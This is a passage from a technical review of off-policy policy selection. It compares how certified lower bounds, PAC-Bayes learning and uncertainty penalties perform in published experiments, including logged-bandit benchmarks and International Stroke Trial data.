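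It is unclear whether the certificates for the two fitted candidates were valid. Kuzborskij and colleagues say that candidates may be trained on the logged data, and they don't mention separate records for fitting when they describe the experiment. If the same records served both purposes, dividing δ by three was not enough, because a different log would have produced different candidates. Reusing the records could explain why the policy fitted to maximise the self-normalised estimate scored 1.000 on it in every trial at 5,000 and 10,000 records, though a very good policy might also score that high on fresh data. Reuse would not affect the ideal policy's certificate, since that policy wasn't fitted to the log, or the rewards in the table, which come from other cases.

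### Avoiding bad choices

Sakhi and colleagues kept the records separate. They used 20% of the cases to fit two candidates, 50% to score all the candidates, and the rest to measure true values. They also put the logging policy itself on the list, along with the ideal policy. Ten repetitions on each of 11 data sets gave 110 selections:

| Score used for choosing | Worse than the logging policy | In between | Best policy |
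|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity estimate | 11 | 24 | 75 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0 | 24 | 86 |
| Implicit exploration | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Second-moment bound, clipped rewards | 0 | 75 | 35 |
| Empirical Bernstein, clipped weights | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Kuzborskij and colleagues | 0 | 110 | 0 |

Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy 86 times, and the self-normalised estimate found it 85 times. But logarithmic smoothing never chose a policy worse than the logging policy, whereas the self-normalised estimate did so ten times. All 21 bad choices by the two estimates were on data sets with fewer than 1,500 cases. Neither estimate made any on the four data sets with more than 5,000 cases.

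An analyst who always kept the logging policy would also make no bad choices, so that result alone isn't impressive. The middle column must include any cases of keeping the logging policy, since that policy is on the list and is neither worse than itself nor the best. The loosest bounds probably led to keeping it most of the time.

The bound by Kuzborskij and colleagues always picked the best policy in their own five-label test but never did here, even though five of the real data sets appear in both papers. A likely reason is that the longer list of candidates here includes the logging policy. Its weights all equal 1, so its bound is relatively narrow, and a far better policy can't rank above it if that policy's bound is much wider. In the original test, all three candidates had wide bounds, so the ideal policy could still come first. The added noise may also have contributed.

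### Learning by maximising a bound

A PAC-Bayes bound can be judged by how much of a learned policy's improvement it certifies. Sakhi and colleagues tested this on four image data sets, with logs of 57,000 to 153,700 records. They trained the logging policies on a twentieth of each training set and varied the policies' randomness, which gave 200 scenarios. They then maximised the linearised logarithmic smoothing bound and measured improvement as a share of the gap between the logging policy's value and a perfect score.

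On average, the certificate guaranteed 26% of the possible improvement and the learned policy achieved 37%, so the guaranteed gain was about seven-tenths of the actual gain. For a logging policy worth 0.51, this would mean a guaranteed value of 0.64 and an actual value of 0.69. Maximising the implicit exploration bound gave a lower guarantee but about equally good policies.

A bound that gives a higher certificate therefore does not necessarily pick a better policy. Aouali and colleagues held the clipping method fixed on two of the same image data sets and varied the bound that the learner maximised. Their two-sided bound produced better policies than the earlier bounds by London and Sandler and by Sakhi and colleagues (2023), except when the logging policy was nearly uniform. For "always B", however, their bound gives a certificate of 0.429, lower than the 0.465 from the 2023 bound.

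Aouali and colleagues also tried a heuristic that keeps the bound's main terms but replaces their coefficients with three tuning constants. It gives no guarantee, but it produced policies at least as good as those from maximising the bound. They suggest that the bound did worse in some tests because they had to approximate it by random sampling, and the two methods performed similarly when the calculation was easier. In the main comparison they chose λ using the data, which their theorem doesn't allow. An analyst can still use any of these methods to propose a policy and then certify it on fresh records.

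### When a penalty leads to a worse choice

Two studies from November 2026 found cases where subtracting a penalty for uncertainty led to a worse choice of policy. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, studied policies that decide which questions to ask before making a prediction. The validation data contained the answers to every question, so Sengupta could replay any policy on them without importance weights. The study compared three ways to choose a policy: by the value a fitted model predicts, by that value minus a bound on the model's error, and by the policy's average result when replayed on the validation data.

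In 108 simulated settings where the training and test data came from the same source, choosing the policy with the highest predicted value found the best one in 107. Subtracting the error bound from the predicted value before choosing lowered the average result by 0.25, on a scale where a correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. With eight times as many validation rows, it still lowered the average by 0.10. The error bound grows with the number of paths a policy can take, so subtracting it favoured policies that plan only one question ahead.

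In another 108 settings, where the training data were misleading, the penalty reduced the average shortfall from 0.029 to 0.016, though the interval for the difference included zero after correction for multiple comparisons.

Sengupta also tested policies that identify one of 111 items by asking yes-or-no questions, with language models supplying the answers. In two cases, choosing the policy with the highest predicted value selected one fitted to a different language model's answers. These policies identified 14% and 16% of the items, while the best available policies identified 54% and 39%. A penalty computed from the model's exact errors would have avoided both mistakes. But when Sengupta estimated the errors from 111 validation rows, the penalty was between 6.0 and 7.2 for every candidate, although policy values range only from 0 to 1. Every lower bound was therefore below −5 and didn't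 help in choosing a policy.

Replaying the policies on the validation rows was never worse than either of the other rules. It also gave a lower bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, that was three to five times tighter. The study is therefore evidence against a loose penalty rather than against lower bounds in general. An ordinary decision log doesn't allow this replay, because each record shows the outcome of only one action. The nearest equivalent is a weighted lower bound computed on held-out records, which is usually much less precise.

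Sayah Varg and colleagues examined how the list of candidate policies affects the result. They added one candidate, a policy that imitates the logged decisions, to the earlier simulation in which their penalised score chose worse policies as the log grew. Adding it reduced the average shortfall from 0.181 to 0.036 with 128,000 logged sequences, and from 0.261 to 0.040 in five new simulated environments.

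The imitator was a good policy in these simulations because the logging policy tended to take well-rewarded actions. When Sayah Varg and colleagues swapped the rewards of the two actions, adding the imitator made the selected policy worse in four of the five environments and made no difference in the fifth. The average shortfall rose from 0.137 to 0.269, although with only five environments the interval for the change included zero.

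| Simulated environments, 128,000 sequences | Shortfall without the imitator | Shortfall with the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 0.181 | 0.036 |
| Five new environments | 0.261 | 0.040 |
| The same five, rewards swapped | 0.137 | 0.269 |

These penalised scores are not guaranteed lower bounds, but Sayah Varg and colleagues show that adding a candidate can lead to a worse choice even when every bound is valid. Suppose a policy worth 0.8 has a lower bound of 0.1. A new candidate worth 0.3 with a lower bound of 0.2 would replace it, because its bound is higher. The loss can't exceed the gap between the first policy's value and its lower bound, which is 0.7 here.

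### Real outcomes

Sayah Varg and colleagues also used data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned aspirin to about half of its 19,435 patients. They hid the patients' ages from the learner and kept an unrepresentative subset of the training data so that treatment appeared to depend on age. They then estimated 14-day survival under the selected policies using 9,717 held-out patients. Adding the imitator changed estimated survival by −0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.14, so there was no detectable benefit or harm. The outcomes were real, but the researchers had constructed both the selection bias and the proxy for age.

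No experiment in this section deployed a selected policy and compared its later rewards with its certificate. Even the trials of stroke treatment and kidney-injury alerts tested policies only on patients whose treatment had already been decided. Such tests can show whether a method works on the recorded population, but not whether the certificate would still hold after deployment, when the patients, the staff or the recording of outcomes may have changed.
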